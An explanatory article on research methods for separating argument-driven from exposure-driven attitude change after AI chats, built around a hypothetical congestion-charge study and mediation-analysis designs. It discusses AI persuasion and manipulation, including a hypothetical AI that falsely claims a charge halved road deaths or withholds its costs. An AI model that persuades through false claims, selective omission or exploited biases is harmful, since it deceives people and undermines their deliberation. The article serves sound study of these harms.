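# Telling argument-driven from exposure-driven attitude change after AI interaction

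## Two ways an attitude can change after talking to an AI

People often change their views somewhat after talking with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. In psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of a policy, a claim or a thing, usually measured by asking for a rating, for instance from 0 to 100. An attitude can shift because the person heard good reasons. It can also shift because an idea came up repeatedly, because other people seemed to hold it, or because the speaker seemed clever or kind. Persuasion researchers have tried to tell these causes apart since at least the 1970s. The problem has become practical with chatbots, since regulators and AI companies now ask whether AI changes opinions by informing people or in some other way.

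### A change of six points

In a hypothetical study, 2,000 adults rate their support for a charge on cars entering city centres. They are then randomly assigned to one of two ten-minute chats with the same AI, which either argues for the charge or talks about gardening. The gardening group is an active control, meaning a comparison group that also talks with an AI but about an unrelated topic, so any effect of chatting or of answering the same question twice applies to both groups. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. Afterwards, the gardening group averages 51 and the other group 57. The difference of 6 percentage points (pp) is the treatment effect of the persuasive chat.

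Random assignment lets researchers call those 6 points an effect. Let Y(1) be the rating a person would give after the persuasive chat and Y(0) the rating the same person would give after the gardening chat. Nobody has both chats, so researchers can't observe Y(1) − Y(0) for any participant. But because chance alone decides who gets which chat, the two groups are similar on average in age, politics, mood and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. The gardening group's average therefore estimates how the other group would have answered after the gardening chat, and the difference between the two averages estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average effect per person.

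Researchers use a similar set-up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after chats that averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the average movement in that study at around 10 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a 0 to 100 scale and a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o as the control. They measured effects of 4.7 pp for ordinary people arguing by text, 8.3 pp for elite competitive debaters and about 13.9 pp for AI systems. By these figures, a six-point change would be weak for a current AI but respectable for a person.

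Nobody can tell from the 6-point difference why participants' attitudes changed. Comparing against the active control removes the effect of what both chats share, such as ten minutes of friendly attention from a machine. The difference still includes the effects of everything found only in the persuasive chat: the evidence, the repeated mention of the charge, any remarks about how popular it is, and whatever authority participants granted the AI on traffic policy. The same average would also result if every participant moved by 6 points or if one in ten moved by 60 and the rest not at all.

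Published work has the same limit. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chats meant to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient shifted those judgements, and that the shifts persisted for 14 days. The paper suggests, only as "one plausible explanation", that AI tailors arguments with unusual precision, but a comparison with a control group cannot test this. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They called their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because participants may have responded to honest persuasion as well as to manipulative cues.

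### Five rival causes

Argument-driven attitude change happens because a person took in reasons or evidence and weighed them. Exposure-driven change comes from contact with a message or speaker, through repetition, familiarity, apparent consensus or attachment, regardless of how strong the reasons are. Because both definitions are causal, they imply that removing one cause from the chat, with everything else kept the same, should reduce the treatment effect by the amount that depended on that cause.

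The first test removes reasons and evidence from the chat. The AI still speaks in favor of the charge for ten minutes, in the same friendly tone and as often as before, but it gives no figures on traffic and no argument about cleaner air. The 6-point change would fall to zero if participants had moved only because of what they learned and weighed, and would stay at 6 if the reasons had no effect. A 2-point change would mean that 4 of the original points depended on the reasons.

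Repetition can change an attitude without giving any reasons. People tend to like things more when they have encountered them before (the mere exposure effect) and to find statements truer when they have heard them before (the illusory truth effect). An AI that argues for ten minutes may mention the charge thirty times. If it instead mentioned the charge once, made its case without repeating any point, and the effect dropped from 6 points to 5, repetition accounted for 1 point. If repetition were the only cause, the effect would almost disappear.

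The AI may also say that most residents of cities with such a charge have come to support it. This appeals to social proof, which means treating other people's apparent agreement as a reason to agree. Cutting those remarks from the study also removes any attitude change they caused, which is all 6 points if participants were simply joining a majority.

Beliefs about the speaker, such as that an AI is neutral or has read everything, are harder to remove because participants already hold them before the chat. Researchers would have to keep the wording of the chat the same and change only who participants think wrote it, for example by attributing it to a stranger with no special knowledge. Any part of the 6 points that then disappeared would have depended on participants' beliefs about the AI.

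Someone who is attached to an AI may adopt its opinions for the sake of the relationship. Attachment has little time to form in ten minutes with an unfamiliar system, so a colder AI making the same case would probably still produce most of the 6-point change. If a person has used a companion app every evening for a year, making the AI colder might reduce the effect much more.

The five subtractions need not add up to 6. Suppose that reasons alone would have moved people by 2 points and trust in the AI alone by 1, and that the two together add another 3 because people accept evidence more readily from a speaker they trust. Removing the reasons leaves 1 point, a loss of 5, and removing the trust leaves 2 points, a loss of 4, so the losses total 9. The losses can also total less than 6. If repetition and social proof would each have produced the whole change alone, removing only one of them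 makes no difference. A claim such as "arguments caused two thirds of the effect" therefore depends on what the researcher held fixed, and mediation analysis, the usual statistical method for dividing an effect among its causes, requires researchers to make that choice explicit.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots. By the 1970s, persuasion experiments had produced contradictory results. An expert speaker raised agreement in some studies, lowered it in others and made no difference in still others. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that the effect of a speaker, or of nearly anything else in a message, depends on how much the audience thinks about the issue. They called this thinking elaboration, which means relating the arguments to what one already knows and judging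 their merits.

When people have both the motivation and the ability to think in this way, they follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and their attitude depends on how good they find the arguments. When either is missing, they follow the peripheral route and rely on cues. A cue is anything in the situation that can change an attitude without scrutiny of the arguments, such as an attractive speaker or an expert's title. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and cues lose influence as scrutiny rises.

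Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the extremes with a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under the new system. Another favours the plan because he finds the Treasury Secretary credible. In the invented study, a participant who drives into the city every morning has a motive to check the AI's figures. A participant who lives in a distant village and answers the survey while cooking has neither the motive nor the attention to check them.

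A person can think hard about a message and still be on the peripheral route. For example, a listener may reason that a speaker who argues against his own interests must be honest, and accept the conclusion for that reason. Petty and Cacioppo class this as peripheral because the listener put no effort into judging the merits of the issue. Thinking on the central route can also be biased, because a person's existing attitude can make favourable or unfavourable thoughts come more easily.

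Research on AI persuasion has adopted the two-route model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as a theoretical starting point and adds that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them often begin to examine the message more closely. A key issue in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) is when attitude change results from thoroughly examining arguments and when it results from superficial cues.

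In Petty and Cacioppo's model, whether an AI's sentence is a reason or a cue depends on the person reading it, so statistics can't simply be classed as reasons and remarks about popularity as cues. They count as an argument any information that lets a person evaluate the thing in question on the dimensions that matter to that person, and these dimensions differ. They imagine a cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may study the list and, if it deals with health, find good reasons in it. A teenage smoker who cares about looking tough may find the relevant information in the picture. For an older non-smoker, the picture is only pleasant scenery that makes the brand briefly more likeable, and a teenage non-smoker may be briefly impressed by the length of the list.

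An experiment by Snyder and DeBono, which Petty and Cacioppo describe, supports the general point. People who pay close attention to the impression they make on others offered more money for products when the advertisements sold an image, such as a cosy evening over coffee. People who care less about impressions offered more when the advertisements described the product, such as the coffee's flavours. Petty and Cacioppo place both groups on the central route, since each was judging what it took to be the product's merits.

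The same applies to the AI's remark that residents elsewhere have come to support the charge. A participant who fears that the next council will scrap the scheme can treat its popularity as evidence that it will last, while another just likes to side with the majority. The same remark produces argument-driven change in the first person and exposure-driven change in the second. The number of claims an AI makes can also work in either way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more fact-checkable claims persuaded more, but they could not say whether each claim added some weight, whether a longer list was more likely to contain the one argument a listener would accept, or whether listeners took quantity as a sign of a strong case. A transcript alone cannot answer such questions, so psychologists have to find out what people did with the message, for example by giving some of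 them strong arguments and others weak ones.

According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, which pooled 134 effects from earlier studies, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, but the model is hard to falsify because almost any result will fit if any feature can play any role. According to a rival theory, the unimodel, people use a single process for both easy and hard information. The distinction between argument-driven and exposure-driven change applies whichever theory is right, because it depends only on whether the attitude would have changed if the reasons had been absent or worse.

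### Legitimate influence and justified belief

Many accounts of acceptable influence rely on a distinction like this one. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) calls an AI's output rationally persuasive if it works by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Because appealing to reasons respects the listener as someone able to decide, the paper separates process harm, the wrong of undermining a person's deliberation even if nothing bad follows, from outcome harm, such as a decision against the person's own interests. On this account, an AI that won the 6 points by deliberately bypassing people's judgement did something wrong even if the charge is an excellent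 policy. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans subliminal techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

These definitions are hard to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, writes that distinguishing manipulation from other forms of power is important and difficult. Real conversations also mix manipulation with legitimate influence, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

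Even clear evidence that the 6-point change was argument-driven would not show that the influence was legitimate or the new attitude justified. Suppose the AI falsely claims that a similar charge halved road deaths in another city. A participant compares the claim with everything she knows about traffic, finds it convincing and raises her rating. Her change is argument-driven because she weighed a reason, but the AI misrepresented the facts, so its output may well have been manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Petty and Cacioppo compare the careful thinking of the central route to a diligent student's work on an exam, which makes correct answers more likely but does not guarantee them.

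The experiments suggest that this happens in practice. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues analysed, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

True claims can also mislead when a relevant fact is missing. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone gives a child a nutritious meal for good reasons, without being able to know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) considers deliberate omission, and argues that a speaker who sincerely believes a conclusion and argues for it honestly can still wrong the listener by withholding a relevant fact to make sure they reach it, though much depends on context. An AI told to argue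 one side of the city-centre charge does something similar, and whether its silence about the costs is objectionable may depend on whether participants know they are hearing an advocate.

Exposure-driven change can be reasonable. Nobody has time to examine every message, and Petty and Cacioppo quote earlier psychologists who thought it might be irrational to try. A participant who has often found an AI accurate on transport questions, and who adopts its view of the charge without checking, is relying on a belief about the speaker. If the AI is reliable on that subject, she may do better than a neighbour who works through the figures himself and misreads them. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition allows for her case, because they condemn exploiting shortcuts only where this is likely to damage the person's decision-making.

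Sheer repetition is a harder case. An AI that mentions the charge thirty times neither forces anyone nor offers evidence by repeating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and that this leaves open whether all other influence is manipulation. If it is, then much ordinary advertising is manipulation, and any of the 6 points that came from repetition are the result of manipulation too.

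## How mediation analysis divides an effect among its causes

Before researchers can say how many of the 6 points in the city-centre charge study came from arguments, they need to define that part of the effect. In mediation analysis, they choose a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome, and estimate how much of the effect passes through it. For the charge, the mediator could be how strong a participant finds the case in its favour, rated from 0 to 100 after the chat and before the final rating.

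### Direct and indirect effects

T is 1 for participants who have the persuasive chat and 0 for those who talk about gardening. M(1) is how strong a participant would find the case after the persuasive chat, and M(0) is how strong the same participant would find it after the gardening chat. The final rating can depend on both the chat and the perceived strength, so Y(t, m) is the rating a participant would give after chat t if they perceived strength m. The total effect for one person is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

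The indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is the difference in ratings from changing the mediator while keeping the chat the same. It compares a participant's rating after the persuasive chat with the rating she would give if she had the same chat but found the case only as strong as she would have after the gardening chat. The direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the difference from changing the chat while keeping the mediator the same. The two add up to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)) cancels.

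The share of an effect attributed to arguments can depend on which chat researchers hold fixed. In the example where reasons alone move people by 2 points, trust alone by 1 and both together by 6, the average ratings are 51 with neither, 53 with reasons only, 52 with trust only and 57 with both. If researchers hold the persuasive chat fixed, the indirect effect through reasons is 57 − 52 = 5, which leaves a direct effect of 1. They can just as well hold the gardening chat fixed. The indirect effect is then Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 53 − 51 = 2, which leaves a direct effect of 57 − 53 = 4. Both pairs add up to 6, so "arguments caused 5 of the 6 points" and "arguments caused 2 of the 6 points" are both true of the same people. The two figures agree only if the mediator has the same effect under either chat, a condition statisticians call no interaction.

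Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), the rating a person would give if they had the persuasive chat but saw the case as if they had talked about gardening. An ordinary experiment also misses one of each person's two ratings, but there the other group supplies the average of the missing ratings, which no group can do for Y(1, M(0)). Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, note that some statisticians dislike drawing conclusions about quantities that can never be observed, while others think science and policy need them.

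The choice of mediator also depends on a theory that the data cannot supply. Imai and colleagues give the example of parents who have a child vaccinated against flu. A virologist would choose the child's antibodies as the mediator. A social scientist might choose the consent form, because reading about the risks could put parents off the second dose. In the charge study, someone who thinks people make up their minds first and judge the arguments afterwards would treat perceived strength as a result of the attitude. Asking about the arguments before the final rating doesn't settle which came first, because participants may have already changed their minds during the chat.

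### Sequential ignorability

The usual analysis, which Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, fits two regressions:

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

Here β₂ is the number of points by which the persuasive chat raises perceived strength, and γ is the difference in rating associated with one extra point of perceived strength among people who had the same chat. The error terms ε₂ and ε₃ capture the variation that the equations leave unexplained. The product β₂γ is the estimated indirect effect, and β₃ is the estimated direct effect.

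Imai and colleagues proved that β₂γ is the average indirect effect if the linear equations are correct and an assumption called sequential ignorability holds. The assumption requires the treatment to be as good as randomly assigned given measured background traits X, which randomizing the chats ensures. It also requires the mediator, perceived strength, to be as good as random among people who had the same chat and share the same measured traits. In symbols, Y(t′, m) must be independent of M(t) given T = t and X = x.

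Randomising the chat does not help meet that second requirement. It makes the persuasive and gardening groups alike on average, but γ comes from comparing people within each group, and how strong they find the arguments is not randomised. People who find the arguments strong may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their ratings.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) show in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that when an experiment randomises only the treatment, and the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero without further assumptions. So from the charge study alone, researchers could not tell whether finding the case stronger made people more favourable or less.

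Green, Ha and Bullock (2010), in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments*, argue that social scientists are right to be interested in how effects come about but often underestimate how hard it is to find out. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, write that statisticians have criticised the regression method of mediation analysis for decades with little result, and that leading journals of social and personality psychology rarely publish an issue without such an analysis. Stuart, Schmid and colleagues (2021) report in *Assumptions Not Often Assessed or Satisfied in Published Mediation Analyses in Psychology and Psychiatry* that published studies often neither check the method's assumptions nor meet them.

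### When openness looks like argument

Suppose the persuasive chat raises perceived argument strength by 10 points, and each extra point causes a 0.2-point rise in support for the charge. The indirect effect is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, or 33% of the 6-point change, and the other 4 points are the direct effect.

Now suppose that participants differ in openness to new ideas, which nobody measures. Open people find the AI's case stronger and also favour new schemes more, whichever chat they have. Within each group, people who rate the AI's case 10 points stronger rate the charge 5 points higher. Two of those points come from the arguments and three from openness, but the regression slope for perceived strength, 0.5, includes both. The estimated indirect effect is 10 × 0.5 = 5 points, so arguments seem to explain 83% of the change. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not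 correct it.

Measuring openness and adding it to both regressions would fix this error, but other traits could cause the same error, such as a general liking for AI or a habit of choosing high numbers on every scale. Researchers can't tell from the data what is missing, so Imai and colleagues proposed in 2010 that they report how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn the result. Its strength is measured by ρ, the correlation between ε₂ and ε₃. Sequential ignorability implies ρ = 0. An unmeasured trait that raises both perceived strength and support makes ρ positive.

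For any assumed ρ, the indirect effect is

(β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

where σ₂ is the standard deviation of perceived strength among people who had the same chat, σ₁ is the standard deviation of their ratings, and ρ̃ is the correlation between the two. All of these except ρ can be estimated from the experiment. If σ₂ is 20, σ₁ is about 21.5 and ρ̃ is about 0.46, the fitted slope is 0.5, and the formula gives these results:

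| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (points) | Share of the 6-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, openness produces a ρ of 0.3, and the indirect effect vanishes at 0.46. In general, the effect vanishes where ρ equals ρ̃. The same paper shows that the square of ρ equals the share of unexplained variation in the mediator that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for the outcome. A trait would therefore have to account for about 46% of both to remove the effect, which is a great deal for one personality trait. But a trait that accounts for only 10% of both makes ρ equal to 0.1 and already lowers the estimate by a point. The analysis therefore gives decent support to the claim that arguments caused some of the attitude change, and much weaker support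 to the claim that they caused most of it. Papers that report only the vanishing point leave out the weaker support for the second claim.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who showed 136 students one of two local newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated indirect effect, through the importance students gave to public order, was −0.51, and it stays negative unless ρ falls below −0.68. The obvious confounder was political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so it could not reverse the sign. In the charge study, the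 obvious confounder is openness, which inflates the estimate. Correcting for it moves the estimate towards zero, so the same threshold would be less reassuring.

This kind of sensitivity analysis covers only confounders that exist before the treatment, so it doesn't account for those the chat itself produces, such as trust in the AI.

### Trust and learning

A conversation changes several things in a person at once. Xuan Yin and Liangjie Hong met this problem while testing new website features at the online marketplace Etsy, where a single change can alter many kinds of behaviour. A better recommendation panel, for instance, drew more clicks but reduced clicks on ordinary search results. In their 2019 paper, *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, they point out that unmeasured mediators that affect one another can violate sequential ignorability.

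In the charge study, participants who come to trust the AI during the chat may accept more of its evidence, and they may also move towards its view simply because they trust it. Trust then confounds the relation between learning and attitude, as openness did. But even if the researchers measure trust, they can't just add it to the regressions as another background trait, because the chat caused it. Imai and colleagues explain that allowing for such a variable requires a further assumption, that the direct effect of the treatment is the same at every level of the mediator.

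Even when researchers know every effect exactly, they can count part of an effect twice if one cause works through another. Suppose the chat raises trust and learning by 10 points each, on similar scales, and 4 points of the rise in learning happen because participants trust the AI more. Each point of learning adds 0.2 to support for the charge, so learning accounts for 2 points of the effect. Trust adds 1 point directly and another 0.8 through learning (4 × 0.2), so it accounts for 1.8. Adding 2 and 1.8 counts the 0.8 twice.

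Yin and Hong solve this by defining a generalised indirect effect for one chosen mediator. It includes the whole change in that mediator, whatever caused it, and anything the mediator then changes. The rest is the generalised direct effect. With learning as the chosen mediator, the indirect effect is 2 points and the direct effect is 4, including the 1 point that comes separately through trust. They prove that two linear regressions can estimate both effects even when the other mediators are unmeasured, provided that all the variables follow linear equations and a modified form of sequential ignorability holds.

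The definition makes the parts add up to the total effect, but it also involves a substantive choice about which cause to credit for the 0.8 points. Those points depend on evidence that participants accepted because they trusted the speaker. Yin and Hong's definition attributes them to learning, while a researcher who had chosen trust as the mediator would attribute them to trust.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods in the behavioural sciences, describes a related bias that is probably more common. When a regression includes one mediator but omits others that correlate with it, the estimated effect of the included mediator contains some of theirs. A study of AI persuasion that measures only perceived argument strength will therefore tend to attribute to arguments part of the effect of trust or liking.

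### Manipulating the mediator

One response is to randomise the mediator as well. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) argued in *Establishing a Causal Chain* that a series of experiments is better than mediation analysis when a proposed psychological process is easy to manipulate and to measure. One experiment would show that the persuasive chat makes people find the case stronger. Another would make some people find the case stronger in some other way and show that this raises their support.

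Imai and colleagues replied in 2013 that the two links can't be combined into a chain unless people respond alike. Suppose the chat raises half the participants' rating of the case's strength by 30 points, but each extra point lowers their support by 0.1 because they resent being sold something. The other half had expected a better case, so the chat lowers their rating by 10 points, and each point of perceived strength raises their support by 0.5. On average, the chat raises perceived strength by 10 points and each point raises support by 0.2, so multiplying the averages gives an indirect effect of +2. The actual indirect effects are −3 in the first half and −5 in the second, for an average of −4. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only when the people whose perception of the case changes most are neither more nor less responsive to it than everyone else.

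The regression method has the same weakness. In a simulation in the course notes *Topics III*, a treatment raises the mediator for half the people and lowers it for the rest. The mediator raises the outcome in the first group and lowers it in the second. The whole effect of the treatment goes through the mediator, yet the regression gives the mediator a coefficient of exactly zero.

The parallel design, which Imai and colleagues analyse in the 2013 paper, combines both kinds of experiment. Researchers split participants at random. One half takes part in an ordinary experiment, with the chat randomised and perceived strength only measured. In the other half, the researchers randomise both the chat and perceived strength. The calculation has three steps:

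1. The ordinary experiment gives the total effect, here 6 points.
2. In the other experiment, researchers compare the persuasive chat with the gardening chat at each level of perceived strength and average the differences. This gives the direct effect, here 4 points.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves an indirect effect of 2 points.

This requires that people respond to an argument's perceived strength in the same way whether researchers induced that perception or it arose unprompted. To raise perceived strength in the gardening group, researchers might tell participants that economists have found the case for the charge convincing. But that appeal to authority could change participants' attitudes even if the arguments had no effect, and the subtraction would no longer separate the causes. Some neuroscience experiments come closer to meeting the requirement, though they use a device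 with no equivalent for changing how convincing people find an argument. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to reject unfair offers of money. Every participant wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether it was switched on.

The design also assumes that treatment and mediator do not interact for any individual. Imai and colleagues construct a population of two equally common types whose interactions cancel on average. The formula then gives an indirect effect of 0, although the true value is 1, the largest possible on a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers can check whether the interaction is zero on average but not whether it is zero for each person. It is not zero in the charge study, where trust makes reasons count for more. The direct effect there would be 1 point with perceived strength held low and 4 points with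 it held high.

Even without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design narrows the range of possible values for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on an experiment by Brader and colleagues, in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant raised both anxiety and opposition to immigration. In the simulation, the true indirect effect through anxiety, with the negative story held fixed, was a 0.301 increase in the probability of opposing immigration. Randomising only the story left a range from −0.175 to 0.825. The parallel design narrowed it to between 0.090 and 0.693, which is enough to show that the effect is positive.

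A crossover design gives each person both conditions in turn. In the second round, researchers set the mediator to the value it took in the first. This gives them a rating they couldn't otherwise observe, the person's attitude under one condition with the mediator at its value from the other. The design works only if the first round doesn't affect responses in the second. People will still remember a persuasive chat when they start a control chat about gardening, so the design is poorly suited to studying attitudes, except perhaps when the rounds are weeks apart and the first effect has faded.

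In an encouragement design, researchers try to shift the mediator without controlling it directly. They randomly assign participants to receive an encouragement that should raise the mediator, one that should lower it, or none. In the charge study, researchers could offer a random subset a small bonus for answering questions about the AI's evidence, which should make them attend to it. This bonus is less likely to change attitudes by itself than an announcement about economists, but it might suggest that the researchers think the evidence is good. Any attitude change from that would violate the design's assumption that the encouragement affects attitudes only through the mediator.

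The encouragement must also never move anyone's mediator in the wrong direction. Imai and colleagues warn that a writing task meant to increase anxiety could calm some people, because putting a feeling into words can relieve it. Similarly, a participant who feels paid to listen might stop listening. The design is also informative mainly about compliers, the people whose mediator the encouragement changes. In the immigration simulation, they made up 73% of the treated group and 39% of the control group. An estimate for people who learn more when paid may not apply to people who would learn everything, or nothing, whether or not they were paid.

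In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) welcomed the move towards experiments on mediators. But they described three threats to inference that arise mainly or only in mediation analysis, and that even experiments cannot overcome.

### Adding and removing parts of the message

Bullock and Green's alternative is implicit mediation analysis, in which researchers vary the treatment instead of manipulating the mediator directly. They add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators but not others. The charge study uses this method by removing the AI's evidence or its remarks about popularity. An eight-arm experiment on debunking conversations with AI also uses it, removing different ingredients from the conversation.

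Researchers write the full persuasive chat, decide which features should act through which mediator, and produce, for each feature, a version without it. They randomly assign participants to the versions and compare the groups' averages. Because every comparison is between randomised groups, openness can't bias it, and the researchers don't need to measure learning to reach their conclusion.

It is hard to remove only one feature of an AI's messages at a time. An AI told not to give evidence may also write shorter replies, ask more questions or sound less knowledgeable. Participants may then trust it less, and part of the lost effect would come from that loss of trust. The method also can't measure how many points of the effect went through perceived strength, because it tests a feature of the message and only infers what happened in the listener. Researchers can get closer to that estimate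 by running several versions that should differ in how strongly they change the mediator. Data Colada describes this as part of Bullock and Green's approach.

Treatments rarely have the same effect everywhere, and Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, uses this variation to estimate the indirect effect. If the chat raises perceived strength more in some groups than in others, and a stronger case increases support, then support should also rise more in those groups. Researchers plot the chat's average effect on support in each group against its average effect on perceived strength and fit a line. The slope estimates how much support rises with each additional point of perceived strength.

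Suppose the persuasive chat raises perceived strength by 4, 10 and 16 points in three cities and raises support by 4.8, 6 and 7.2 points. The line through these three points has a slope of 0.2 and crosses the support axis at 4, so in the middle city 2 points of the effect on support went through perceived strength and 4 did not. Each city's two average effects come from randomised comparisons, so an unmeasured trait such as openness doesn't distort the slope as it distorted the regression. Fu also corrects for sampling error in the averages. The data can come from separate sites, subgroups of one sample or different doses of the treatment. Fu applied the method to results from six sites in a study of how communities govern shared resources.

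This estimate is valid only if the other mechanisms do not rise and fall with the mediator. Suppose residents also come to trust the AI more in cities where perceived strength rises more, so that the direct effects are 3, 4 and 5 points. The changes in support are then 3.8, 6 and 8.2, and the slope rises to about 0.37. The middle city's indirect effect appears to be 3.7 points when it is really 2. Varying the dose is especially risky because lengthening a chat from five minutes to twenty gives participants more evidence, but also more repetition and more time to grow fond of the AI.

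### Fixing the mediator

Researchers can also hold a mediator at one value for everybody, so that the treatment can't act through it. The remaining effect is the controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) for the chosen value m. In the charge study, participants in both groups could read the same poll, showing that most residents of cities with a charge support it. If the persuasive chat then had a smaller effect than usual, that alone would not show that the difference had passed through perceived popularity.

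That inference can be wrong. Suppose every participant already believes that most residents support such charges, so the chat doesn't change anyone's belief and the indirect effect through popularity is zero. When the researchers fix the belief by showing both groups a poll in which most residents oppose the charge, the chat's effect drops from 6 points to 2. Nothing passed through the mediator, but the effect still drops because the chat works better on people who think the charge is popular. Political scientists call this drop the eliminated effect, and it combines the indirect effect with an interaction between treatment and mediator.

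*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in conjoint experiments, where it is very common. Respondents in these surveys choose between invented profiles whose attributes researchers vary at random, such as two candidates for mayor who differ in race, age and experience. If the profiles leave out the party, American respondents may guess it from the candidate's race, and an effect of race may really be an effect of party. Including the party prevents this guessing, but researchers may then underestimate the importance of race.

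Their solution is to run another experiment in which separate respondents see the same kind of profiles and guess the candidate's party without choosing between candidates. This shows how race changes beliefs about party. Researchers can combine the results with those of the usual experiment, in which both race and party vary at random, to calculate direct and indirect effects. Using separate respondents keeps the question about party from affecting the choice. In Aklin and colleagues' study, the effect of race passed largely through party, and the effect of a nonwhite candidate was positive among Democrats and negative among Republicans. Political experience had a large direct effect and a small indirect one. The gap between the experiments with and without party labels did not always match the indirect effect.

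Researchers could use the method to study what people infer from the label "AI". One group would read a recommendation on the charge from an adviser whose type, accuracy and neutrality vary at random. Another group would see only the adviser's type and guess the rest. But the method still relies on the strong assumptions of mediation analysis, and it suits mediators that researchers can write into a profile, such as an adviser's accuracy. They can't write into a profile that a participant has found an argument convincing.

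### Crossing arguments with repetition

A crossed design, which researchers also call a factorial design, varies two or more features of the message independently and uses every combination. For the charge, the AI would either give evidence and arguments or give none, and would mention the charge either once or thirty times. With the gardening group at 51 as before, the four average ratings might be:

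| | One mention | Thirty mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 52 | 53 |
| Arguments | 56 | 57 |

Arguments add 4 points whether or not the AI repeats itself, and repetition adds 1 point with or without arguments. The remaining point of the 6-point total comes from whatever all four versions share, such as an AI that openly favours the charge.

This design differs from a series of subtractions because it includes a cell with neither arguments nor repetition. Running only the full chat, the chat without arguments and the chat without repetition would give the other three cells, which would be the same whatever the value of the fourth. If the fourth cell were 51 instead of 52, repetition would add 2 points by itself but only 1 when arguments were present, and the two causes would partly substitute for each other. If it were 53, repetition would add nothing without arguments but still 1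 point with them, perhaps because people need to hear a reason several times before it persuades them.

Researchers have begun to use crossed designs with AI conversations. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 469 US participants to argue with a chatbot about a political issue. They crossed three features to make eight versions: whether participants argued for or against their own view, whether the chatbot was adversarial or collaborative, and whether participants were offered a bonus. Participants' stances moved further towards the other side when they defended their own view, with the chatbot supplying the opposing case, than when they argued against it (d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). The chatbot's style made little difference to those who defended their own view.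 Among those who argued against it, the collaborative style reduced hostility towards political opponents more than the adversarial style did (d = 0.26). Researchers who varied only the style and had everyone defend their own view would have concluded that style hardly matters.

A crossed design measures the effect of adding arguments, which is close to argument-driven change but not identical to it. Some participants may have weighed the arguments and others may have been impressed by their number, and the 4 points include both effects. Varying the quality of the arguments while holding their number constant would separate the two. In practice, arguments and mentions are hard to vary separately because each new argument for the charge is likely to mention it again. The version with arguments and one mention therefore needs careful wording, and the versions without arguments need something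 else to fill the time. Because the AI's replies are not scripted, instructing it to mention the charge once does not guarantee that it will.

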